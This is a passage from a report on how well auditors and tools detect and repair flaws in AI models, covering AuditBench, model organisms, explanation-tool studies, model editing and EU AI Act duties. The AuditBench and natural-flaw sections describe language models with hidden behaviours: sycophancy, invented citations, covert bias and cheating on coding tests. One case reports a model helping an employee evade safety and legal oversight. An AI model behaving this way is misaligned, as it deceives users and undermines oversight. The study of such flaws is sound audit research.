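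Extra time does not remove the risk of confirmation and may increase it. Compliance reviewers often check that a firm followed its documented procedure, and people with the decision rule seem to have done something similar. The credit trial suggests two simple precautions. A reviewer could decide how a sample of cases ought to come out before reading how the model decides them. The firm could also list the inputs that it holds but the model does not use, with their values for each sampled applicant, so that an ignored income is as visible as a debt-collection record. Neither precaution has direct experimental support yet.

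Regulators also work in teams, so one reviewer may catch a flaw that another misses. In the credit trial, 31% of people with the decision rule caught the ignored income. If five reviewers each had that chance independently, at least one would catch it 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵). With the data overview, which had an individual rate of 51%, the figure would be 97%. More reviewers also mean more false alarms. About 6% of people challenged the correct refusal, so under the same assumption at least one of five reviewers would challenge it 27% of the time, and the team would need a way to settle disagreements.

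The calculation assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. They probably won't if they have all read the same persuasive explanation from the firm. A supervisor could preserve some of that independence by withholding the explanation from some reviewers until everyone has recorded a first judgement.

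## Tests of auditing tools on models with known flaws

The consumers and clinicians in the last section judged one decision at a time. An auditor can question a system for days and choose what to ask next. To measure how well this works, researchers put a flaw into a model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what the flaw is, and count how often the investigator identifies it. They run the test with and without a particular tool, so that

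uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The subtraction matters because some flaws show up in ordinary conversation. A tool with a 60% success rate adds nothing if plain questions also succeed 60% of the time.

The test ends once the investigator has named the flaw. The investigator doesn't have to establish how many people it affects, choose a remedy or defend a decision to the firm. The investigators are also very different from regulators, since most are AI agents, students or members of the public.

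### An AI investigator and 56 flawed models

AuditBench, the set of 56 language models from Sheshadri and colleagues, covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russian interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained four models, each in a different way.

The investigator is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. At the end it lists ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Each tool is tested in 896 runs, 16 per model.

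| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Two similar black-box tools | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| Simpler versions of these three tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use an extra language model to write a varied set of prompts, then return all the answers at once. The simpler versions, which leave the agent to write its own prompts, gave no benefit. An audit team buying such a tool should therefore ask how much of the work it leaves to the user.

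The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the four types of model. They made little difference on a second type and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points on the other two. Neither sparse autoencoders nor the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there, gave much benefit on any type.

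Some tools had large effects on single behaviours that the averages don't show. One set of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Other models praise the work of Anthropic's researchers without reservation but treat everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but with a black-box tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

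The type of model mattered about as much as the tool. Average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. These rates matter to a regulator when a firm reports that an audit found nothing. Suppose half of all submitted models have a hidden flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has a 30% chance of being flawed if the audit finds 58% of flaws (0.42 / 1.42), and a 44% chance if it finds 22% (0.78 / 1.78).

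AuditBench can't measure how many false alarms an audit raises, because every model in it has a planted flaw. An investigator who makes nine wrong guesses and one right one also receives a full score. Real audits raise false alarms. The query-based audit of clinical models described earlier, for example, listed more problems on clean models than on flawed ones.

### Why the right evidence may not help

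Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's results. One is that the agent doesn't use the tool properly. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler black-box tools, the agent never used it. The agent with this tool succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the tool's automated version reliably exposed.

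Tools can also add noise. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions of their own as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that the other agents almost never raised. Agents with summaries therefore found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without them, but found a bias about animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty caused a worse kind of noise, because the steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have.

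An auditing agent can miss the right hypothesis even when it has clear evidence. Some models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder came close to revealing this by picking out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other models become more excitable as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

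A stronger agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Human auditors may make different mistakes. The noise problem seems the most likely to affect them too, because an auditor who starts with the firm's own risk report could easily spend the available time on the risks it lists.

### Flaws that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour that ordinary training had produced, rather than planted flaws, mostly in real conversations with users. The confusion over "max" and "min" described earlier is one of their cases. In another, a model helped an employee secretly get round safety review and legal oversight. They traced this to a line in the model's instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A compliance officer could check that explanation by deleting the line and running the request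 again.

Their test grades an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour has changed. Renaming "max" and "min", for example, cut the error rate by 83 percentage points. The claim that an edit changes the behaviour counts as true if the rate moves by at least 50 points and false if it moves by at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original exchange and, with or without a tool that reads the model's activations, estimates the probability that the claim is true.

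None of the three tools improved these predictions. The result was the same when OpenAI's and Google's models made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night tuning each tool's prompts and settings. The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out.

The same kinds of tools had helped in several earlier tests with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves an obvious trace. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, that concept is active even in unrelated conversations, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. A natural flaw usually comes from something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. That concept is also active, but so are the concepts from the rest of the prompt, and the tools rarely indicate which one caused the behaviour.

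Karvonen and colleagues re-examined the case of Claude answering English prompts in Russian, described earlier, and three others from the same paper. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The Russian case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a common defence of white-box tools, which is that they suggest hypotheses for other methods to confirm. An auditor could start by asking a capable model for likely causes, which takes almost no effort.

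They also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. When they trained two models to predict the effects of edits, each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own, so there was no sign that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

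These tests give only indirect evidence about the cases where white-box tools matter most. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who can edit the prompt can get the right answer without a tool. But no simple edit can show whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Failure on the easier problem is a bad sign for this harder one, but doesn't prove that the tools are useless there.

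### How planting a flaw can distort the test

Planting a flaw can also make the test less realistic by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that a deliberately flawed model, or "model organism", should reliably show the flaw, keep the original model's general abilities, and otherwise write and process text much as the original does.

It is surprisingly hard to establish that a test model reliably shows its intended flaw. One test model tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. A high rate of that diagnosis among women isn't enough evidence, because the model might give it to everybody. The researchers therefore also measure the rate on the same cases without the patient's gender, where it should be low.

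They then re-examined models that other groups had released. One group had trained small models to follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. In 80 of these models, conversational quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's score. One could only answer yes or no and gave no reasons when asked, which made it harder to audit. An investigator could fail to find the flaw in such a model because training damaged the model's ability to answer questions, even if the flaw would otherwise be easy to find.

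Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the 80 models by a different method that did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, the lens worked better on those whose general knowledge was closer to the original model's, with a correlation of 0.76. Other training methods left traces in the activations that revealed the flaw, so the training method can distort a test by making the flaw either harder or easier to find.

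These are correlations, and the clearest ones concern a single tool, but they still make it harder to rank tools from a test like AuditBench, where the logit lens did poorly. Wang, Bau and Wallace list AuditBench among the projects that reported only how strongly the models show the planted behaviour. That seems slightly unfair, because Sheshadri and colleagues also report checks for unintended behaviour and for damage to instruction-following. A firm that cites a tool's success on planted flaws should be able to produce such checks.

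### Student auditors with AI assistants

Human teams have taken similar tests. Sheshadri and colleagues describe one in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Such tests are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied 71 students on one university course, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system fail. The students tested a shopping assistant with no planted flaw, so the study has no list of right answers. Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with AI agents that suggested test questions, flagged possible failures and drafted the report. About half did the assisted session first.

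When students had help, the average share of test questions that made the shopping assistant fail rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 never made it fail, with or without help.

The students usually accepted the AI's suggestions. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 assisted exchanges, and the student recorded the same type of failure in 264 of those and the same severity in 222. AI drafts were available for 160 reports, and the students submitted 150 of these drafts unedited. One student said that with AI help they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

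The high agreement is a concern because many of the flags may have been wrong. Park and colleagues count only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attacks, so at least 224 flags were on the other exchanges. Some of these may be real but milder faults, though several students complained that the AI flagged harmless answers. Students also rated 43% of assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone, and their assisted reports were about three times as long. A supervisor reading these reports would see more failures, described in more detail and rated as more serious, with little sign of how much a person had checked.

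The study can't separate deference from honest agreement, because the students saw each flag before they recorded their own view. Automation bias could explain the low rate of editing, but so could the classroom setting and the 12-minute limit. Four industry practitioners who later reviewed the records wanted to know what the auditors had tested, whether each failure could be reproduced after a fix, and how reliable the AI assistants were. The low rate of editing suggests that the assistants' reliability was a reasonable concern.

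### Earlier tests with explanation tools

Older studies tested whether people could find planted faults in image classifiers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a classifier. One made it label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. They first gave 16 saliency methods pictures that contained a fault's trigger, a big advantage that a real auditor wouldn't have. Most of the methods struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple program that traces edges.

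Casper and colleagues then tried nine tools that generate new images designed to provoke the faulty answer. A thousand people saw the results and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single tool raised the success rate above 50%. Showing the output of all nine together worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool worked when the trigger was an overall visual style, such as wood grain. Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, because the model learns them so strongly. Participants also had a list of eight options, which a real auditor would not have.

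Knowing what to look for makes a large difference to how people judge a flawed model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant cue in the picture, and the researchers warned only one of two groups about such cues. The table gives the median rating on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

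| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the flawed model only when they had both the warning and the concept scores, which show how strongly a concept chosen in advance affects the model's answers. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective against an unknown cue. That may be a little too harsh, because even without a warning, saliency maps and concept scores lowered the flawed model's typical rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. The lower rating is a useful hint of trouble, but not enough to stop a deployment.

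False alarms are also a problem. In separate tests on X-rays, saliency maps highlighted a hospital's tag even when the model did not rely on it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It offers a way to score how well any explanation method detects an unknown cue, and its subtitle claims that some may be effective. But a good score doesn't establish that a person using the method will notice the cue. For now, an auditor would do better to draw up a list of suspected cues beforehand with people who know the field, then test each one.

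### Finding failing groups and measuring bias

An auditor can run a subgroup search without naming the cue in advance. For images, a program collects pictures on which the model does badly, and a person works out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that different people formed different hypotheses from the same group of pictures. Even when a description fitted most of the group, the model did not necessarily fail on all pictures of that kind. If an auditor sees that most of the failures show dogs on snow, the next step is to collect new pictures of dogs on snow and measure the model's error rate on them. Disagreement between auditors is useful because it gives them more hypotheses to test.

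Users' opinions of such tools are weak evidence of whether the tools help them find the right flaw. In *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022), four data scientists and engineers used a tool that displays subgroups on which a model fails. They rated it 6.75 out of 7 for helping them understand the model's bias, but the study did not measure whether they had understood it correctly.

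An explanation can also reveal the right kind of bias but give a wrong estimate of its size, which matters when a regulator has to choose a proportionate remedy. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained classifiers to distinguish doctors from nurses. They varied the proportion of men among the doctors in the training pictures and reversed the mix for nurses. They examined 200 heatmaps per model themselves and counted those that focused on gendered features such as the face or hair.

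| Men among the doctors in training | Accuracy gap between groups (points) | Heatmaps showing bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 19% |
| 75% | 3.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 16% |
| 25% | 9.2 | 18% |
| 0% | 25.9 | 19% |

The share of suspicious heatmaps hardly changes even though the accuracy gap varies widely. (The group accuracies in the paper imply a gap of 4.0 rather than 2.0 for the balanced model, but this doesn't affect the pattern.) An auditor who saw 16% for the balanced model and 19% for the one whose training data showed only male doctors could not tell that the second model's accuracy gap was more than four times as large. A more complex measure, based on wrong predictions with suspicious heatmaps, tracked the gap better but needed many more heatmaps and ranked the two most biased models in the wrong order.

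Tong and Kagal conclude that for a single attribute, labelling the pictures by hand and comparing error rates works better than any of their heatmap measures. They find heatmaps more promising when many attributes might matter, because one heatmap can reveal any of them. That suggests using heatmaps to decide which attributes to label, and error rates to measure the bias.

### Misleading cues in medical models

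Explanation tools have found faults in medical models that nobody put there deliberately. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit by DeGrave and colleagues of classifiers that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The auditors used saliency maps and an image generator that transforms an X-ray to reveal the features that distinguish one class from the other. Some classifiers relied on the patient's position, or on markers such as the letter "R" that labels the right side of the body.

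A generated image can show a physician more precisely than a heatmap which cue a classifier may be using. A bright patch near the shoulder on a heatmap could indicate the bone, the lung or the letter marker. If the letter changes between two versions of the X-ray, a physician can name the cue and will know that it has nothing to do with the disease. But the generator might also change something that the classifier ignores, so the auditor still has to cover the letter on real X-rays and check whether the classifier's answers change.

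Physicians can also recognise a bad cue in a plain list of inputs. Abgrall and colleagues mention a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of hospital records. A visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death. The association is real, so using it would improve the model's accuracy on records from the same hospital, and accuracy figures would not reveal the danger. A clinician can see that the predictions could go wrong if the pattern of religious visits changed, and that staff might then act too late.

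## Studies in which people repair a model or propose repairs

A clinician who sees that a model relies on priests' visits has found a fault but still has to decide what to do about it. The hospital could delete the input, reduce its weight, or keep it and warn staff, and the explanation that exposed the fault doesn't show which is right. Researchers can't tell whether the explanation led to a good repair unless a comparison group tries to fix the same model without it.

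### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model was a set of readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later AAAS talk, recounts that the team asked the project's doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real.

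*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why a model can associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model trained on those records correctly predicts that asthmatics will do well under the usual care. But if a hospital used that prediction to decide whom to send home, asthmatics would lose the intensive care that lowered their risk.

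The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.) The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatics. But they rejected the networks because they couldn't see what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

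Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a *generalised additive model*. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Each f is a curve that a physician can read on a graph, and an editor can change one curve without affecting the others. The asthma pattern appeared again in a version with ten extra terms for pairs of inputs. That version reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and the much less readable random forests (0.846).

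An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose the term subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds of a patient whose predicted risk is 10%. Deleting the term raises the predicted risk to about 15%, and reversing its sign raises it to about 23%. Choosing between these edits requires clinical judgement, because the records can't show which figure is right. They mostly show how asthmatics fared with intensive care, and the hospital needs to know how they would fare without it.

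Whether to delete a pattern also depends on what the model is for. In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Insurers want to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and the asthma pattern helps predict that. An official reviewing a deletion should therefore ask which decision the model supports.

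Deleting the asthma term may not be enough. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the model's predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. If they are right, a patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease would still get a misleadingly low score after the edit. Measuring accuracy on other patients from the same records wouldn't reveal this, because those patients also received the usual care.

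### Physicians who edit the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets physicians edit a model's curves without writing code. The user selects part of a curve and can smooth it, flatten it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or remove its effect. The screen shows how each edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and for chosen groups, and which kinds of patients the edit affects most. The tool also keeps a history of edits, with comments, and lets the user undo edits.

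In one study, a physician on the research team edited a model for deciding which children should receive treatment for sepsis, based on data from 26,564 patients. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, although a high fever is a warning sign. The team suspected that doctors had delayed treatment while they waited to see whether fever-reducing drugs worked. The physician flattened the dip so that the model would not underestimate these children's risk.

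Another edit raised the predicted risk for children with very low blood pressure. The model had learned that the risk fell as readings dropped further below normal, but it had few such readings, and many of them were probably measurement errors. The physician accepted that the edit might cause more false alarms, because missing a case of sepsis is worse. For prostate-cancer screening, where the team considers false alarms much riskier, it might lower the predicted risk instead.

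The team also edited the pneumonia model by removing the effect of asthma, which gave asthmatics an average risk. They called this a step in the right direction that needed further experiments. The model also gave patients over 100 roughly the same risk as people 30 years younger, so the team set their risk equal to that of slightly younger patients. This change lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two more errors among the 5,000 patients in the sample. Both were false alarms among the 28 patients the edit affected, and women were overrepresented in that group.

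These figures show that the age edit barely reduced accuracy, at least on a sample drawn from the training data. Finding out whether it would make care safer would require results from a hospital that used the edited model. The team expected a large hospital to adapt the edited sepsis model for use, but the paper has no results from patients.

Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. All built additive models at work, and four worked in finance. They rated it an average of 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. They had volunteered through the message board of a software library for additive models, so they were probably a sympathetic audience.

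In one of the curves, the model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little more. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway. One wanted a steadier relationship between debt and score, and thought that other inputs, such as the number of open accounts, would account for inexperience. The other did not want people to score lower for having no debt. A third participant kept the pattern, and a fourth was uncomfortable with changing it and would have consulted finance experts first.

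These participants understood the curve in much the same way but disagreed about the repair. The study set no correct answer, so it can't show who was right. For a regulator, this means that a firm that has clearly explained a flaw must still justify its chosen repair.

Some of those reasons may have little to do with accuracy or fairness. Two participants said they had to remove counterintuitive patterns because lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and one of them wanted models that were easier to explain when applicants phoned. A smoother curve could make those calls easier without improving the decisions. The explanation still matches what the model does, though, because the edit changes the model itself, unlike the adjustments that He and colleagues made to their insulin explanations.

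One participant worried that anyone could use the tool to add whatever relationship they wanted. Wang, Kale and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't prevent harmful or malicious edits, and call for research on how to audit and regulate model editing. An auditor could start by asking for the edit history, which the same participant expected to use when documenting models for review.

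### Switching off parts of a text classifier

*FIND* (2020) describes a way for people to use explanations to correct a neural network that classifies text, an approach that researchers call *explanatory debugging*. The method displays each of the network's internal features as a word cloud, and people say which class the words suggest. In a model that sorts favourable from unfavourable reviews, for example, a feature whose words seem favourable should not push the model towards "unfavourable". If it does, people can switch the feature off.

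Leaving out a constant, the final layer computes

score for class c = Σᵢ Q_cᵢ · W_cᵢ · fᵢ

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, W_cᵢ is its weight for class c, and Q_cᵢ is a switch. All the switches start at 1, and disabling a feature sets its switches to 0 for every class. The method then retrains the weights on the original data while keeping the features and switches fixed, so the disabled feature can't come back.

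This division of labour suits domain experts, who need to understand only the words. But switching off a feature removes everything it does, including anything useful, so a mistaken judgement could make the model worse. Retraining on the original data also leaves the source of the fault in place, so other features might take over the unwanted pattern, as the bank branch did for the postcode in the earlier credit example. An auditor could check for this by testing the repaired model on texts in which the misleading cue no longer appears with the same answer.

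People may also switch off a correct pattern because it surprises them. A reviewer who did this would switch off the asthma rule, although an insurer would have good reason to keep it.

### Forcing a model to use permitted concepts

A regulator could avoid case-by-case repairs by ordering a firm to make its model base decisions only on factors the law permits. *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) tested such a model on car-accident claims from a global insurance company. The model reads a written account of a collision and decides whether the insured driver is liable, partly liable or not liable. Its decision should depend on facts such as whether the driver ran a red light, not on the driver's gender or nationality.

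An expert defined eight concepts, including "insured vehicle liable" and "claimant vehicle took no defensive action". Two outside companies marked passages that showed these concepts in 2,000 accounts. The model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, z, and compares it with a prototype, p, which is the average of the marked examples for a concept:

similarity = log[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

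The similarity is high when the sentence is close to the prototype, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. Each concept's score comes from the sentence that matches it best. The model then weights these scores to reach a decision. The expert fixed whether each concept counts for or against each outcome, and training could change only the size of the weight, so the concept "Insured vehicle liable" can never count against a finding of liability.

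For each version Kenny and Shah tried, the table gives its accuracy on liability decisions and how often it ranked a sentence's known concept first or among the top three.

| Version | Correct decisions | Right concept first | Right concept in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.7% | – | – |
| Prototypes learned freely, sentences read in context | 69.0% | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| Permitted concepts, sentences read in context | 66.3% | 19.8% | 50.9% |
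| Permitted concepts, sentences read separately | 60.8% | 45.9% | 75.9% |

The version that recognised the concepts best made about eight more wrong decisions per 100 claims than the original model. On a public dataset of beer reviews, the same method reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 77.4%. Kenny and Shah report an average loss of 7.34 percentage points over the two datasets. Prototypes alone did not reduce accuracy, since the model that learned its own did as well as the original. However, those prototypes matched the permitted concepts no better than chance (12.5% for first place).

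Kenny and Shah suggest that the loss of accuracy will often be acceptable, because firms can't use black-box models in many sensitive settings. A regulator should look just as closely at the other columns. An insurer ordered to use permitted concepts could nominally comply with the version that reads sentences in context and lose only 2.4 points of accuracy, but that version ranks the right concept first only a fifth of the time. The order would need to specify how well the model must recognise the concepts.

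Even the best version puts the right concept first in only 45.9% of cases, partly because people also disagree about the concepts. The two labelling companies agreed 61.2% of the time under a lenient standard and 2.65% of the time on the exact wording. Kenny and Shah treat 61.2% as the ceiling, so by their measure the best version reaches about three quarters of what is achievable.

A concept's score may respond to factors that its name doesn't suggest. If the score for "insured vehicle liable" rises when a sentence mentions a driver's nationality, the model is using a forbidden factor under a permitted label. An auditor could check for this by submitting pairs of accounts that differ only in nationality and comparing the scores. The study reports no such test, so it shows that a firm can impose the structure, but not that the structure keeps forbidden factors out.

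Kenny and Shah also ran a pilot with eight of the insurer's claims adjusters. Each judged eight accounts, four of them with the model's decision and the sentence that most influenced that decision. The adjusters took 110 seconds on average with this help and 123 seconds without it, a small difference given how widely their times varied. Their confidence was almost the same, at 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without it.

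The pilot's statistically significant result is weaker than it looks. The researchers divided the adjusters into five who were faster with the AI and three who were slower, then found that the two groups differed. Grouping people by their results makes such a difference almost inevitable. The pilot also compared working with the AI to working without any AI, so it can't show whether permitted concepts help more than the original model would. Kenny and Shah acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

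The adjusters made only one mistake in the pilot, which left almost no room for improvement. None of the accounts involved shared liability, so the cases may have been unusually clear. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how adjusters would handle the roughly four in ten cases that this model gets wrong in the main test.

### Proposals that nobody carried out

The editing and insurance studies measured at least one property of a changed model. Researchers have also studied how people outside a development team can describe a fault so that developers can fix it. Two recent projects of this kind collected proposals and opinions about those proposals, but did not change the faulty systems.

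In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 students at a US university to look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The students could compare the images from two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which involved such a comparison.

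The report form asks what the student saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the output would look like if the problem were fixed. The developers Deng and colleagues interviewed found the last answer useful because it clarifies what the person objected to, though they did not necessarily expect to carry out the suggested fix. For example, a complaint that pictures of poor people "look wrong" could concern their clothes, their race or the quality of the image, and each would call for a different repair.

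Eighty-four paid reviewers then checked whether the reports made sense. On average, about 80% of reviewers understood why the reporter found the output harmful. When they did not, the main reason was unclear writing. In a few cases, most reviewers missed a harm that the whole research team understood. Deng and colleagues suspect that some of these reports came from people in marginalised groups who were underrepresented among the reviewers. A company that discarded reports by majority vote could therefore lose reports of harms that its own staff would not have thought of.

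Ten industry practitioners who evaluate generative AI read the reports, and all of them said the reports would help them understand and reduce harms. Several also wanted severity ratings and expected to need tools for summarising large numbers of reports. But the practitioners were reviewing reports about someone else's system and only imagined how they would use them. No developer changed a model in response, so the study can't show whether a clear report leads to a successful repair.

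Several practitioners in the interviews also said they would prioritize findings that surprised other users. One reasoned that such findings would attract attention on social media. Deng and colleagues object that this priority serves the company's reputation more than the people harmed. A regulator who forwards complaints to a firm could reasonably ask how the firm ranks them.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) use past failures to suggest repairs. Their tool compares a new AI product with 2,034 documented incidents and displays the five most relevant. For each, it generates a scenario in which something similar happens to the product, rates likelihood, harm and urgency, and suggests remedies. A team working on a digital wallet, for example, might see an incident in which users of a chatbot service could read each other's private conversations.

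Twenty-one students and researchers with AI experience drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including feasibility and rigour. The study had no comparison group, and only the participants rated the plans. People who spend more time on a plan may well rate it higher even without a tool. Tang and colleagues recognise this and do not attribute the higher ratings to the tool alone.

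Tang and colleagues also report that participants valued explanations that linked failures to possible responses. The finding is plausible but rests mainly on one participant, who wanted to know "What can be done, how it can be done" and asked for remedies specific to the industry. Others wanted to know whether a remedy was feasible and which safeguards the product already had. One noted that a privacy scenario may not apply if the company has users' informed consent.

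These requests match what a remediation statement has to contain. Tang and colleagues added existing safeguards and the cost and feasibility of remedies to the features the tool compares. They then had a language model compare the tool's recommended incidents with those from a simple text search, and it chose the tool's in 91.4% of comparisons. Neither the participants nor the researchers applied a suggested remedy to a product, so the study gives no evidence on whether the remedies work.

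## What regulators ask for: rules, guidance and interviews

Public authorities can sometimes order a developer to carry out a repair, which nobody in the last two projects could do. When they can, the law determines what the developer has to tell them. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended two years later, sets out these duties in unusual detail.

### Five duties in the EU AI Act

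The Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems used to assess creditworthiness, recruit staff or price life insurance, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The *provider* develops a system and the *deployer* uses it, so a bank that buys a credit model is a deployer. The 2024 text contains five duties to explain or correct a high-risk system.

| Duty | Who receives the account | What it covers |
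|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities and certification bodies | Design logic and trade-offs, data, signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Deployers | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the output |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Deployers and distributors; also authorities if the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | What is wrong and what the provider has done about it |
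| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | The authority where the incident happened | The incident, followed by an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | A person whom a decision significantly affects | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

None of these articles prescribes an explanation method. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output, but the instructions have to describe the system's technical means of explaining it only "where applicable", so a provider could easily argue that an accuracy table alone is enough.

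The duties to correct are firmer. A provider that has reason to think a system breaks the rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. The general deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days, but it is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule matters for remediation because a firm that quickly retrains a faulty model may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

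The individual has a right to an explanation from the deployer. Svea Ekonomi's first reply to the Finnish applicant, that its decision required no justification, would clearly not satisfy that right.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It came into force on 27 July 2026, days before those duties were due to start. The rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, are in a separate chapter and already apply.

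| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
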